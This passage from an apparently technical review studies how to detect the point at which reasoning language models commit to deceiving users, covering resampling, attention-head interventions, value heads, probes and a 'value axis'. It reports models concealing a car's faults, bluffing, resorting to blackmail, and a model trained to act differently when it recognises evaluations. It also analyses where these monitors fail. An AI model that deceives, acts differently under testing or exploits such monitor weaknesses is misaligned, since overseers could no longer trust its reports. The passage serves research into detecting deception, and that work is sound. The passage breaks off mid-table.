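Merrill and Srivastava also asked crowd workers to read the traces in two tests, each with 100 examples and five workers per example. In the first test, workers read a short excerpt that ended just before or just after the jump sentence, then predicted what the model would do. All the traces ended in deception, which workers predicted by majority vote in 26.1 percent of cases without the jump sentence and 78.7 percent with it.

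In the second test, workers marked the earliest sentence at which the decision became clear. They saw no clear decision in 34.2 percent of responses. When a majority chose a sentence, it matched the detected jump 96.8 percent of the time. Individual workers who chose a sentence matched the jump less often, from 63.0 percent of the time for gpt-oss-20b to 88.4 percent for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Many jumps therefore fall on sentences that people recognise as decisions, although the 96.8 percent figure excludes the traces that readers found unclear.

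The labels have weaknesses. Maze Guide counts any direction off the shortest path as deceptive, even an honest mistake. In Car Sales, the label comes from the model's choice between "disclose" and "conceal", so it could be wrong if the written reply doesn't match. Merrill and Srivastava stress that they never instruct a model to deceive, but the maze guide's instructions give it the goal of keeping the explorer in the maze longer, and bluffing is a normal move in the card game. The results may not carry over to models that deceive without such clear incentives.

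### Predicting jumps from text and internal activity

Merrill and Srivastava next tested whether a classifier could recognise a jump from the prefix alone, without resampling. They trained it on four settings and tested it on the fifth, so it could not rely on words specific to one setting. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across the four models for jumps toward deception.

| Information given to the classifier | AUROC |
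|---|---|
| Word counts, latest sentence | 0.482–0.544 |
| Word counts, whole prefix | 0.470–0.530 |
| Final-layer hidden state | 0.645–0.714 |
| Attention patterns | 0.641–0.729 |
| Attention patterns and compressed hidden state | 0.701–0.755 |

Word counts did little better than guessing. The words that signal commitment differ between settings, with "commission" and "risk" common at jumps in Investment Advisor, and "conceal" and "revealing" in Car Sales. Human readers could often recognise the decision, so the text does contain information about it. A language model reading the same prefixes would be a stronger baseline than word counts.

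The attention features measure how much the last token attends to different parts of the earlier text. The most useful ones compared the weight on the current sentence with the weight on earlier text, or tracked how this balance changed from one sentence to the next. Measures of how widely attention was spread were less useful.

An AUROC of 0.73 is well above chance but too low for a practical alarm. If the scores at jumps and at other boundaries follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm set to catch half of all jumps would also go off at about 19 percent of the other boundaries. In a trace with 59 boundaries and one jump, that would be about 11 false alarms.

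### Changing the model at the jump

Merrill and Srivastava then tested whether specific attention heads help cause deceptive commitment. Attention heads are small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each jump, they ran the model on the deceptive sentence but replaced the activations of selected heads with those from an honest continuation of the same prefix. If these heads support the deceptive choice, the replacement should make the deceptive sentence less likely.

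They selected the heads on Bluff, using the smallest tested set that at least halved the deceptive sentence's average probability per token. The sets ranged from 8 heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B (0.8 percent of its heads) to 128 in gpt-oss-20b (8.3 percent). On new Bluff examples, the replacement lowered this probability by 45.5 to 75.4 percent. The next table gives the average reduction in the other settings, along with four controls.

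| Intervention | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Llama-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, honest activations | 52.8% | 48.2% | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| Selected heads, activations from unrelated deceptive sentences | 18.7% | 20.6% | 21.0% | 69.1% |
| Selected heads, push in a deceptive direction | 10.8% | 6.6% | 1.1% | 50.6% |
| Random heads | 12.6% | 11.4% | 3.1% | 28.8% |
| Random heads from the same layers | 12.8% | 10.4% | 4.7% | 31.4% |

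For the two Qwen models, honest activations had more than twice the effect of unrelated deceptive ones, which is good evidence that the content of the activations matters. The evidence is weak for gpt-oss-20b. Unrelated deceptive activations lowered the probability by 69.1 percent, so most of the effect could come from disrupting the heads, regardless of what the new activations contain. The measure also tracks the probability of only one exact sentence, and the model might still tell the same lie in other words.

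Merrill and Srivastava tested the selected heads more directly by steering R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They averaged the difference between honest and deceptive activations at these heads. Starting from ten prefixes with a high deception rate in each setting, they added this vector while the model wrote the next 50 tokens. The deception rate fell in every setting, and the average fell from 63.0 to 51.9 percent. The heads therefore affect what the model does as well as how it words one sentence, but more than half of the continuations still ended in deception. The model could also return to deception after the steering stopped at 50 tokens.

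### From sentences to single tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied single tokens in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, using questions and stories instead of deception. They tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At each token, they sampled 30 continuations from every alternative with a probability of at least 5 percent. They then used a statistical test to look for sudden changes in the distribution of final answers.

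In one example, the model had to identify an American actress from her birth date. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the model wrote "Mia", after which nearly all continuations gave the answer Mia Sara. Other sudden changes occurred at unremarkable tokens such as an opening bracket. The share of traces with at least one sudden change ranged from zero on a coin-flip task to 63 percent on a task about joining the last letters of names. Analysing one trace took about a million tokens.

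Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) introduced a search that uses less compute to find "pivotal tokens", which sharply change the chance of a correct answer. The search compares the probability of a correct answer at the start and end of a stretch of text. If the two differ by more than a set amount, it splits the stretch and repeats the comparison on each part, until it reaches single tokens. Microsoft used the results as training data, pairing a token that raised the probability with one that lowered it. Like the adaptive search for deception, this method can miss changes that cancel out within a stretch. If the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and returns to 0.3 by the end, the search stops without splitting the stretch.

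In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing every token, with 64 continuations each. They studied seven small open models on mathematics problems. A "cliff token" is one at which the estimated chance of a correct answer drops by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors, or 0.18 to 0.24 depending on the probabilities. Analyzing 1,610 traces took 4,047 hours on high-end graphics processors. Doubling the length of a trace roughly quadruples the computation, because it has twice as many prefixes to test and each continuation is about twice as long.

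To test whether cliff tokens matter, Ko and colleagues sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff in traces that ended in a wrong answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on school-level problems, 60 percent of continuations were correct without the cliff token and 23 percent with it. Because the continuations were new, noise in the original estimates cannot explain the difference. Cliffs were often reversible, since 32.4 percent of traces with at least one cliff still reached the correct answer. Depending on the model, 38 to 82 percent of cliff tokens were the model's most likely choice at that point, so always picking the most likely token would not avoid them.

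The cliff rule does not adjust for the number of tokens it tests. If the true probability stayed at 0.5, the rule would still flag about one token in 300 by chance. When Ko and colleagues compared the probability only at every fourth token, they found 40.7 percent of the cliffs, and at every thirty-second token they found 34.5 percent. They attribute the missed cliffs to drops that recover within a few tokens. But some of the missed cliffs may be false ones, since a drop caused by noise would also disappear at the next estimate.

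Token-level tests would take a great deal of compute for deception. Sixty sentences of 14 words contain roughly 1,100 tokens, so testing each token with 50 continuations would take 55,000 continuations. Finding the jump sentence first and then testing only its tokens would take less compute, adding about 900 continuations to those used to find the sentence.

### When the model would have written the sentence anyway

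A jump compares the probability after a sentence with the average over everything the model might have written in its place, including sentences with the same meaning. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) instead samples 100 continuations from just before a sentence and keeps only those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning. It then compares their final answers with those from continuations that include the original sentence.

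In the car example, 20 of 100 continuations follow sentence 3 with a thought like sentence 4. Those 20 have a 0.80 chance of ending in deception, while the other 80 average 0.11. Sentence 4 therefore raises the probability by 0.55 over the overall average of 0.25, and by 0.69 over the alternatives.

If the model were instead 90 percent likely to write such a thought, the average before sentence 4 would already be about 0.73. The jump would shrink to 0.07, while the difference from the alternatives would stay at 0.69. The model would have been nearly committed before sentence 4, although sentence 4 would still express the decision. Jumps are therefore better for finding when the outcome became likely, and the filtered comparison for finding which content it depends on.

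Bogdan and colleagues found that, in 20 mathematics traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered earlier steps had the largest effects. When they instead forced an answer after each sentence, calculations appeared most important. A calculation can change the forced answer even if an earlier plan made that calculation almost certain, so forcing answers may make the decision appear later than it was.

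Researchers can also replace a sentence with one they wrote, but this puts text in the trace that the model might never produce. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that such edits had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks compared with resampling. They also found that a model's stated reasons can be misleading, since sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether models resorted to blackmail.

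### Scoring a readout against the resampled curve

Value heads and probes take far less compute than resampling, and researchers can test them on a set of resampled traces. Three useful tests are whether their predictions match the measured probabilities, whether they distinguish between traces from the same prompt, and whether they change where the measured probability jumps.

A calibration check groups the prefixes by the readout's output and compares each group's average output with its average resampled probability. If the readout is calibrated, prefixes with an output near 0.8 should lead to deception about 80 percent of the time. With M continuations per prefix, noise in the resampled estimates adds p(1 − p)/M to the average squared error, which at p = 0.5 is 0.005 with 50 continuations and 0.025 with ten. Even a perfect readout would show this error, so it should be subtracted. The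 prefixes should also come from random or evenly spaced positions, because adaptive search mostly tests prefixes near a jump.

**Separation within a prompt.** A readout can be well calibrated and have a high AUROC without containing any information about when the model commits. For example, the model might deceive the buyer in 90 of 100 traces when the car seller's prompt describes a faulty gearbox, and in 10 of 100 when it describes only a scratched door. A readout that uses only the prompt would give 0.9 to every prefix from the first prompt and 0.1 to every prefix from the second.

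The 100 deceptive and 100 honest traces form 10,000 pairs:

| Deceptive trace | Honest trace | Pairs | Credit toward AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | Scratch | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Gearbox | Gearbox | 900 | 450 (ties) |
| Scratch | Scratch | 900 | 450 (ties) |
| Scratch | Gearbox | 100 | 0 |

The AUROC is 9,000/10,000, or 0.90. Among traces from either prompt alone, it is 0.50, the same as guessing. The readout is also perfectly calibrated, because the average probability over all traces from a prompt stays the same as the model generates them. But its output never changes during a trace, so it cannot show when the model commits.

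Real probes can have this flaw. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) examined a probe that predicts whether a reasoning model will solve a mathematics problem. After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. On another set of traces, using the success rate of other attempts at the same problem as the predictor gave an AUROC of 0.873, without any information from the trace itself. After testing whether the probe could distinguish between attempts at the same problem, the paper concluded that it mainly detects information about the problem, not whether a particular attempt will succeed.

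Comparing traces from the same prompt removes this shortcut but may leave others. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared correct and incorrect responses to the same question. In 78 percent of 237 pairs, the incorrect response stated its answer earlier. The probe ranked 76 percent of these pairs correctly but only 52 percent of the rest. The probe may therefore have detected how soon a response would state its answer, which was correlated with whether the answer was correct.

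**Distance from the jump.** This test measures how many sentences before or after the measured jump the readout has its largest rise. A readout can perfectly separate traces from the same prompt and still rise far from the jump. For example, if the measured jump is at sentence 20 but the readout rises only at sentence 58, when the model writes out its decision, the AUROC at the end of the trace could be 1.0 even though the readout is 38 sentences late. The test should also include traces without a jump, to measure how often the readout rises when the probability does not.

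A simple rule based on position is a useful baseline. Jumps toward deception came 57 to 67 percent of the way through the reasoning on average, so always guessing 60 percent might do fairly well. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil and Belkhiter, 2026) tested whether probes could find the step at which a mathematical reasoning trace failed. No single probe located it more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the trace.

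The transfer results for deception have not passed this kind of test. Merrill and Srivastava compute their AUROCs over boundaries from many prompts and positions, so part of the signal could come from differences between prompts or from how far the reasoning had progressed. Scoring boundaries within each trace and comparing the results with a position-only baseline would show how much information the attention features contain about timing.

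## Training a value head to score each token

A value head can score every prefix of a response in one pass through the text, whereas resampling needs dozens of continuations for each prefix. Several studies have compared value heads with values estimated by resampling, almost entirely on mathematics, and the standard value head design did poorly.

### What the head learns from

At each token, a language model turns its last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A value head takes the same hidden state and outputs a single number. In the simplest version, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the head has the same form as a linear probe, with learned weights w for the hidden state h and a constant b:

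V(s) = w · h + b

Hidden states in Qwen3-4B contain 2,560 numbers, so a linear value head would have only 2,561 parameters. The head can be attached to the model that writes the text or to a separate network, called a critic. As Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) explain in *VinePPO*, a separate critic often starts as a copy of the language model with a value head in place of the vocabulary layer. Developers then train the whole copy, which takes 112 gigabytes of memory for a model with 7 billion parameters.

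Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the best-known training algorithm that uses a critic. The model writes a response, the response receives a reward, and that final reward becomes the target for every prefix of the response. If an 800-token response receives a reward of 1, all 800 prefixes have a target of 1, including those that end before the model has done anything to earn it. Training then reduces the squared difference between the value head's outputs and these targets.

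The method works because responses that begin alike can end differently. Suppose 100 responses pass through equivalent prefixes, and 25 of them earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. If the value head outputs v at these prefixes, its average squared error is 0.25(1 − v)² + 0.75v², which is smallest at v = 0.25, the true value.

In practice, a long prefix almost never occurs twice, so the head must learn which prefixes are alike. Each response, however long, also provides only one outcome. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* that the head must use this sparse information to learn both what earns a reward and how the model will probably continue.

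PPO also limits how far a prediction can move in one round of training. In the pseudocode from *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), moving an output closer to its target stops reducing the loss once the output has moved a set distance from its old value.

### Final rewards and TD targets

TD learning uses the head's own next prediction as the target. Most implementations can mix this with the final reward through a smoothing setting, λ, between 0 and 1. With TD errors δ and a discount γ, the target for prefix t is:

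target = V(t) + δ(t) + γλδ(t+1) + (γλ)²δ(t+2) + …

Suppose a half-trained value head predicts deception in the used-car example. The reply hides the gearbox fault, so the final reward is 1. With γ = 1, the predictions give these targets:

| Sentence | Prediction | TD error | Target, λ = 0 | Target, λ = 0.5 | Target, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1 |
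| 3 | 0.40 | +0.30 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The TD errors add up to 0.70, the difference between the final reward and the first prediction. At sentence 4 with λ = 0.5, the target is 0.70 + 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.95.

With λ = 1, every target is the final reward, which is correct on average but noisy. For example, a prefix with a true value of 0.25 gets a target of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0, the targets vary less, but they include any error in the next prediction. The target for sentence 1 is then 0.20, which would lower the prediction even though the reply turned out to be deceptive. Information about the ending reaches early prefixes only after many rounds of training.

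The true continuation probability jumps by 0.55 at sentence 4. This head's prediction rises by 0.30 there and by 0.20 at each of sentences 3 and 5. The largest rise is in the right place, but the predictions make a sudden commitment look gradual.

The choice of λ and γ matters more for long responses. With λ = 0.95, a TD error 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.006, so the final reward barely affects the early targets. A discount below 1 would distort the curve. If the chance of deception stayed at 0.5 and γ were 0.99, the value would still rise from 0.07 with 200 tokens remaining to 0.41 with 20 remaining. Lambert notes that value functions for language models often use a discount of 1, which avoids this distortion.

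PPO also uses λ to assign credit to each token. With λ = 1, a token's credit is the final reward minus the current prediction. With λ = 0, it is the TD error alone, so training depends entirely on whether the predictions change at the right tokens.

### Why a head describes only one policy

The targets come from responses the current model wrote, so they change whenever the model changes. Suppose further training makes the car seller's model less likely to follow sentence 3 with a thought about hiding the gearbox. The true value of the prefix ending at sentence 3 might fall from 0.25 to 0.08, although the text is the same. A head trained on the older model's responses would still output 0.25. PPO changes the model with every update, so the head needs continued training on new responses.

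Many current training methods don't produce a value head. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the most widely used, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Every token in a response gets the same credit. This avoids training a critic to predict values. A critic roughly doubles the resources needed for training, according to *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026).

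An overseer of a model trained this way could fit a value head afterwards. Lambert describes a close relative of the value function, the outcome reward model, which learns from fixed labels and predicts at every token whether the finished response will be correct. If the labels marked deception and the responses came from the deployed model, it would instead estimate the probability that the finished response will be deceptive. A process reward model would be less suitable because it scores whether each step is sound. It might give "The gearbox slips when the engine is cold" a high score even if the model was likely to hide the fault later.

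### How accurate standard critics are

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested a PPO critic for DeepSeekMath 7B, a mathematics model, on competition problems. They estimated the true value after each reasoning step from 256 continuations and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that estimate. The critic's accuracy rose during training to about 65 percent. Estimates from resampling a few continuations per step (nine by default) were correct 70 to 90 percent of the time.

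This measure is not very informative about uncertain steps. If the true value is 0.5, no result from nine continuations counts as correct, because the nearest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56. The high accuracy of resampling must therefore come largely from steps where success was already almost certain or almost impossible. A critic could also score well on such steps and still miss the moment when the outcome changed.

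Two further tests are more relevant to commitment. In one, the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic scored the best one highest. For most of training, it did so about as often as chance. In the other, they measured error by position and found that the critic's predictions got worse as the reasoning went on, while resampling became more accurate. They suggest that memorization helps the critic with early steps, which resemble the training data, but less with later steps, which are more varied.

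This problem did not show up in explained variance, a standard training metric that measures how much of the variation in rewards the critic's predictions account for. The explained variance was high, between 0.7 and 0.9. Some of that could come from memorizing which training problems were easy, which would not help to find the step where a solution failed.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence of this problem in *Hista and Numca*. They froze a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained a critic on its responses, and tested the critic on about 5,000 prefixes from 1,000 mathematics problems. They used 20 continuations of each prefix to calculate its reference value. They compared the critic with a baseline that gave every prefix the average reward for its problem.

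| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Problem average | 0.164 |
| Critic on unseen responses, λ = 0.95 | 0.169 |
| Critic on unseen responses, λ = 1 | 0.161 |
| Critic on responses it had trained on, λ = 1 | 0.152 |

On unseen responses, the critic was in practice no more accurate than always predicting the problem average, and its outputs clustered tightly around that average. Such a critic is little better than a readout that uses only the prompt. Some of the error in every row is noise in the reference values, since an estimate from 20 continuations is off by 0.09 on average when the true value is 0.5. But this noise affects all the methods, so it cannot explain why the critic did no better than the average.

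Chen and colleagues reduced the error to 0.136 with a simple rule that needs no critic. The rule groups responses to the same problem by the numbers that have appeared so far and averages the final rewards in each group. Its lower error shows that the text contained information the critic did not use. On science questions, where numbers are less informative, the rule did no better than the average.

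### A critic that adds up changes

Wang and colleagues tested whether critics correctly predict the direction in which value changes. They took responses from Qwen3-8B-Base at five stages of training and estimated the value at nine points in each response, from 10 to 90 percent of its length, by sampling 128 continuations per point, or about 5.9 million in total. Between neighbouring points, the PPO critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the estimate 50.34 percent of the time at the first stage and 45.91 percent at the last, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

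One of the critic's errors was especially large. A response correctly worked out a case of an equation and then wrongly stated, "The only solution is x=0". The chance of a correct answer fell by 0.992 according to resampling, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

A standard value head outputs a new value at every token. In Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), the head instead outputs a change in log-odds, and the method adds up the changes so far and converts the total into a probability. The changes can be added because each new piece of text multiplies the odds of the outcome by some factor, which adds the logarithm of that factor to the log-odds.

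In the car example, outputs of −1.4, 0.1, 0.2, 2.5 and 1.5 would give running totals of −1.4, −1.3, −1.1, 1.4 and 2.9, which convert to probabilities of 0.20, 0.21, 0.25, 0.80 and 0.95. The jump at sentence 4 appears as a single large output. The head needs no labels for individual changes, because each output affects every later prediction and the head learns from the errors in all of them.

The new design clearly improved training. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 45.9 percent after TPPO and 37.5 percent after standard PPO. The improvement in the critic itself was smaller. When the researchers trained both kinds of critic on responses from the same fixed model, they got these results:

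| Critic | Correct direction, all changes | Correct direction, changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.7% | 53.9% |

Even a perfect critic would score below 100 percent on this test, because the direction of the resampled change is random wherever the true value stays level. If that happened in half of the intervals, a perfect critic would score about 75 percent. TPPO scores well below even that. The test also counts a change of 0.02 as much as one of 0.9. A version restricted to changes above 0.3 would be more useful for studying commitment, since a monitor only has to detect large changes.

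The points are also a tenth of a response apart, so in a trace of 60 sentences, the correct direction would narrow a change down to about six sentences. On separate competition problems, TPPO's predictions had smaller errors than the PPO critic's at every position tested, but the errors still grew toward the end.

### Showing the critic other attempts

Manvi and colleagues instead gave the critic more information. Before it scores a response, their critic reads other responses to the same prompt, each with its final reward. These show what a successful response looks like and how the model usually behaves. The critic must not be given the reward of the response it is scoring. When the researchers included that response and its reward among the examples, the critic copied the reward to every token, and its predictions had no correlation with those of the normal version.

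They trained critics for Qwen3-1.7B on math problems with 32 responses each. To test accuracy, they sampled eight continuations from each of nine points in 16 responses.

| Part of the response | Error without other attempts | Error with other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The paper describes these figures as squared errors. If so, the standard critic did worse in the middle third than a constant guess of 0.5, whose squared error is at most 0.25. The other attempts reduced the error by more than half in every third. But each third contained only about 48 points, all from the same 16 responses, so the exact figures are uncertain.

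The paper also shows how the predictions changed in four responses. In one, the predicted value drops when the model chooses a wrong formula for counting permutations. In another, it drops when the model writes that cos β − sin β equals 1/2 instead of 0. Both drops come before the final answer. In the other two, the value rises when the model corrects a mistake or changes to a better strategy. A monitor for commitment would need to detect such changes, but four examples are too few to show how often the critic's predictions change at the right step or at a harmless one.

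Training results provide stronger, though indirect, evidence. The researchers trained the model on 1,024 responses using each critic, then tested the model on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Critic | Score, λ = 0.99 | Score, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| With other attempts | 16.6% | 29.3% |

GRPO reached 19.0 percent in the same setting. With λ = 0, credit depends almost entirely on changes in the predicted value. Only the critic that had seen other attempts produced changes good enough to learn from, so those changes must contain information about individual tokens.

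To use this critic as a monitor, an overseer would have to sample and label other responses to each new prompt. Thirty-one responses would be about 1 percent of the 3,000 continuations needed to resample a 60-sentence trace at every sentence boundary. Sampling and labeling them would be too slow for most live conversations but could suit a later investigation of a suspicious response.

### Using the model as its own critic

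Choi and colleagues replaced the critic with a linear probe on the hidden states of the model being trained. For Qwen3-4B, the probe uses hidden states from layer 19, averaged over the last ten prompt tokens and, separately, over the last ten reasoning tokens. It also uses three measures of how uncertain the model was about its next token. The training run already produces these inputs, so the probe adds very little computation.

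The probe had a lower error than a separate critic in 16 of 20 comparisons, which covered four models and five datasets of mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. Both were trained on the same 4,096 examples. For Qwen3-4B on one set of mathematics problems, the probe's error was 0.141 and the critic's was 0.262. The probe had an advantage, however, because it received the prompt and a finished response, while the critic received only the prompt.

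The probe learns to predict the average reward of other responses to the same prompt, and during training its prediction for one response is used as the baseline for another. It therefore estimates how likely the model is to solve a problem, but it isn't trained to find the token where a particular attempt goes wrong. Choi and colleagues leave token-level predictions to future work.

The choice of layer made little difference. The correlation with the true average was 0.807 at layer 1 and 0.834 at layer 19. The first layer has processed the text very little, so much of the signal may come from the uncertainty measures or from simple features of the wording.

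The method gives every token in a response the same credit, yet it trained models slightly better than PPO with a full token-level critic, averaging 50.1 percent against 49.3 percent on seven mathematics competitions. The standard critic's token-level predictions therefore seem to have added little in this setting.

### From mathematical errors to harm

These results support using value heads to narrow down where a mathematical solution failed, but only with designs that go beyond the standard critic. The studies above all test task rewards, such as correct answers and working code, and none tests predictions of harm.

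Standard critics are weak in the parts of a response where jumps toward deception tend to occur. In Merrill and Srivastava's deception experiments, these jumps came, on average, a little past the middle of the reasoning. Manvi and colleagues found the largest errors in the middle third of responses, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that errors grew as the reasoning continued.

Harm is also much rarer than a wrong answer. If a model deceived users in one of every 1,000 responses, a training set of 4,096 responses would contain about four deceptive ones. A head that always output 0 would have an average squared error of 0.001 but would never detect deception. Showing the critic other attempts would rarely help, because 31 other responses to a typical prompt would all be honest about 97 percent of the time, and the critic would then have no deceptive example for comparison.

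The labels are also less reliable, since a judge of deception makes more mistakes than a program that checks a mathematical answer. A wrong equation is wrong whatever comes next, so a critic with enough mathematical ability could detect it. But a sentence like "If I leave out the gearbox, he will probably buy today" might lead to a lie or to "but he has a right to know", so the head can score it correctly only if it has learned how this particular model tends to continue.

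Resampled data could remove some of these obstacles. Half of the traces in Merrill and Srivastava's dataset are deceptive, and a value head could learn from the dataset's estimated probabilities instead of from single outcomes. With 50 continuations per prefix, the noise in each target would have one-fiftieth of the variance it has in a single outcome. Testing the head on prompts and settings absent from its training data would show whether it had learned to recognise commitment or only which situations tend to produce deception.

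## Finding a value signal the model already has

Training a value head takes many scored responses, and when harm is rare, few of them are harmful. But a language model might already estimate, as it writes, how well its attempt is going. If the hidden states represent this estimate in the same way across tasks, researchers could find it using tasks unrelated to harm and then read it in any text the model writes.

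### Building the value axis

Jiang and colleagues used a guessing game to look for such an estimate in Qwen3-8B. A player receives one paragraph at a time and rewrites it to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash or naming a musical instrument. The only feedback is +1 or −1, and the player has up to five attempts per paragraph. Real games were noisy, so they had a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 300 games in Qwen's style. In each game, the player discovers the rule at a randomly chosen paragraph and satisfies it on the first attempt from then on.

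The axis comes from the first paragraph after the discovery. Suppose the rule is to include a dash, and the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The text satisfies the rule only once the dash appears. The researchers averaged the hidden states after the dash, subtracted the average of those before it, and then averaged this difference over all the games:

v = average over games of (mean hidden state after − mean hidden state before)

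To score a new text, they calculate the cosine between v and the hidden state at each token, then average the cosines. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If v were (1, 0), a hidden state of (3, 4) would have a cosine of 0.6 and one of (4, 3) would have a cosine of 0.8.

On 25 rules not used to build the axis, the versions from layers 21 and 22 separated tokens before the rule was met from tokens after it with an AUROC above 0.95. Jiang and colleagues used layer 21 for their main tests. The high AUROC is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tokens after the dash always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked only position could also score well. The words that the axis makes more likely are mixed evidence too. They include Chinese phrases for "figure out a way" and "bonus points", but the top two mean "other issues" and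 "omission". Tests on tasks without a hidden rule are more informative.

### Mathematics, backtracking and code

The researchers had Qwen3-8B answer 455 competition mathematics problems, then asked it 100 times per problem whether its answer was correct. They used the share of "yes" replies as the model's stated confidence. The axis, read over the ten tokens before the reply, separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75. It also scored higher on "yes" than on "no". This reversed when the researchers asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis does not simply respond to the word "yes".

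A second test examined how the score on this axis changed during the reasoning. Of 4,550 attempts at the same problems, 1,584 contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck". These attempts scored lower on average than the rest, and the score dropped sharply around the point where the model backtracked. This result is the closest to what a commitment monitor would have to detect, because it concerns a change within a trace. However, it doesn't show whether the score rises when a model settles on a course.

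For code, the researchers compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with damaged versions. The correct version usually scored higher. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, was 1.05 when they shuffled the lines and 0.69 when they replaced the variable names with single letters. Code with real bugs or syntax errors was harder to distinguish from correct code. Renaming variables doesn't stop code from working, so the axis must respond partly to how orderly or familiar the code looks.

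Steering showed that the axis also affects behaviour. Adding it to the hidden states made the model more likely to call its answer correct and less likely to backtrack, and its code had fewer comments. Subtracting it had the opposite effects and produced code with long, rambling comments. Steering at several later layers gave similar results.

### How training changes the axis

Jiang and colleagues next used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a short list. The share of trials in which that word had the highest value on the list rose from 21 percent before training, close to chance, to 36.2 percent afterwards. They trained ten other copies to avoid a word, and the share of trials in which that word had the lowest value rose from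 21.9 to 27.3 percent.

The models' choices changed much more than the axis did. The copies picked their preferred word 27 percent of the time before training and 88 percent after. So in many trials, a model reliably chose a word that did not have the highest value.

The effect also spread to unrelated tasks. When the researchers told a model to use its preferred word in variable names, it wrote shorter code with fewer comments, much as it did under positive steering. A monitor could therefore show a rise in value just because the text contains a phrase that training happened to reward.

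Where the word appeared also mattered. In ten of the trained models, the share of trials in which the preferred word ranked highest rose from 24.1 to 35.9 percent when the word was in the model's own response, but only from 19.3 to 20.2 percent when it was in the user's message. The researchers built a second direction, the "boundary" axis, by comparing the paragraph after the first success with the paragraph in which the player discovered the rule. This axis rose in both positions, and adding it to a word in the user's message made the model choose that word more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the boundary axis reflects how good something is, while the value axis reflects the model's confidence in its current course.

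On that reading, a model should score low on the axis when it is unsure how to respond. The researchers scored 57,432 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, at the last token before the reply. Requests to extract information from a supplied text made up 33 percent of the highest-scoring quarter and none of the lowest. Politically sensitive questions tended to score low, and "is Taiwan China?" was among the lowest of all. A request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake* was also among the lowest, so a low value is not specific to political risk. The same model without post-training showed none of these trends.

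In the last case, other researchers had trained a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model to behave differently in tests. From documents about an invented evaluation company, Wood Labs, the model had learned to treat any mention of the company as a sign of an evaluation. Jiang and colleagues built a new axis for Nemotron and read it at layer 26. Prompts that mentioned Wood Labs scored higher than deployment prompts, with a Cohen's d of about 0.7, compared with almost zero before the training. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69. The model may associate evaluation with reward, or evaluations may have clearer criteria for success. Either way, a high value in a deception test could come from the model recognising the test.

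### Neurons that track value and TD errors

The value axis uses every coordinate of the hidden state. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, asked whether a few coordinates are enough. They used TD to train a small network to predict from a frozen model's hidden states whether the model's answer would be correct. This probe is a simple critic. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights and checked how well the probe still worked.

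The predictor's AUROC barely fell when fewer than 1 percent of the coordinates remained. Xu and colleagues call these remaining coordinates "value neurons". In most of their tests, they read the neurons before the model had written anything, when the neurons can reflect only the prompt. Across four models and two benchmarks, the average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the length of the question. For the smallest model, question length did better on both benchmarks. At the last token of a response, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8, but by then the model has already written its answer. These figures do not show when the prediction changes during the response.

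Xu and colleagues also set these neurons to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer at a time. The table gives the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model's accuracy was 75.2 percent without intervention. The last column gives the results for neurons from a probe trained to predict the next token instead of the reward.

| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Next-token neurons removed |
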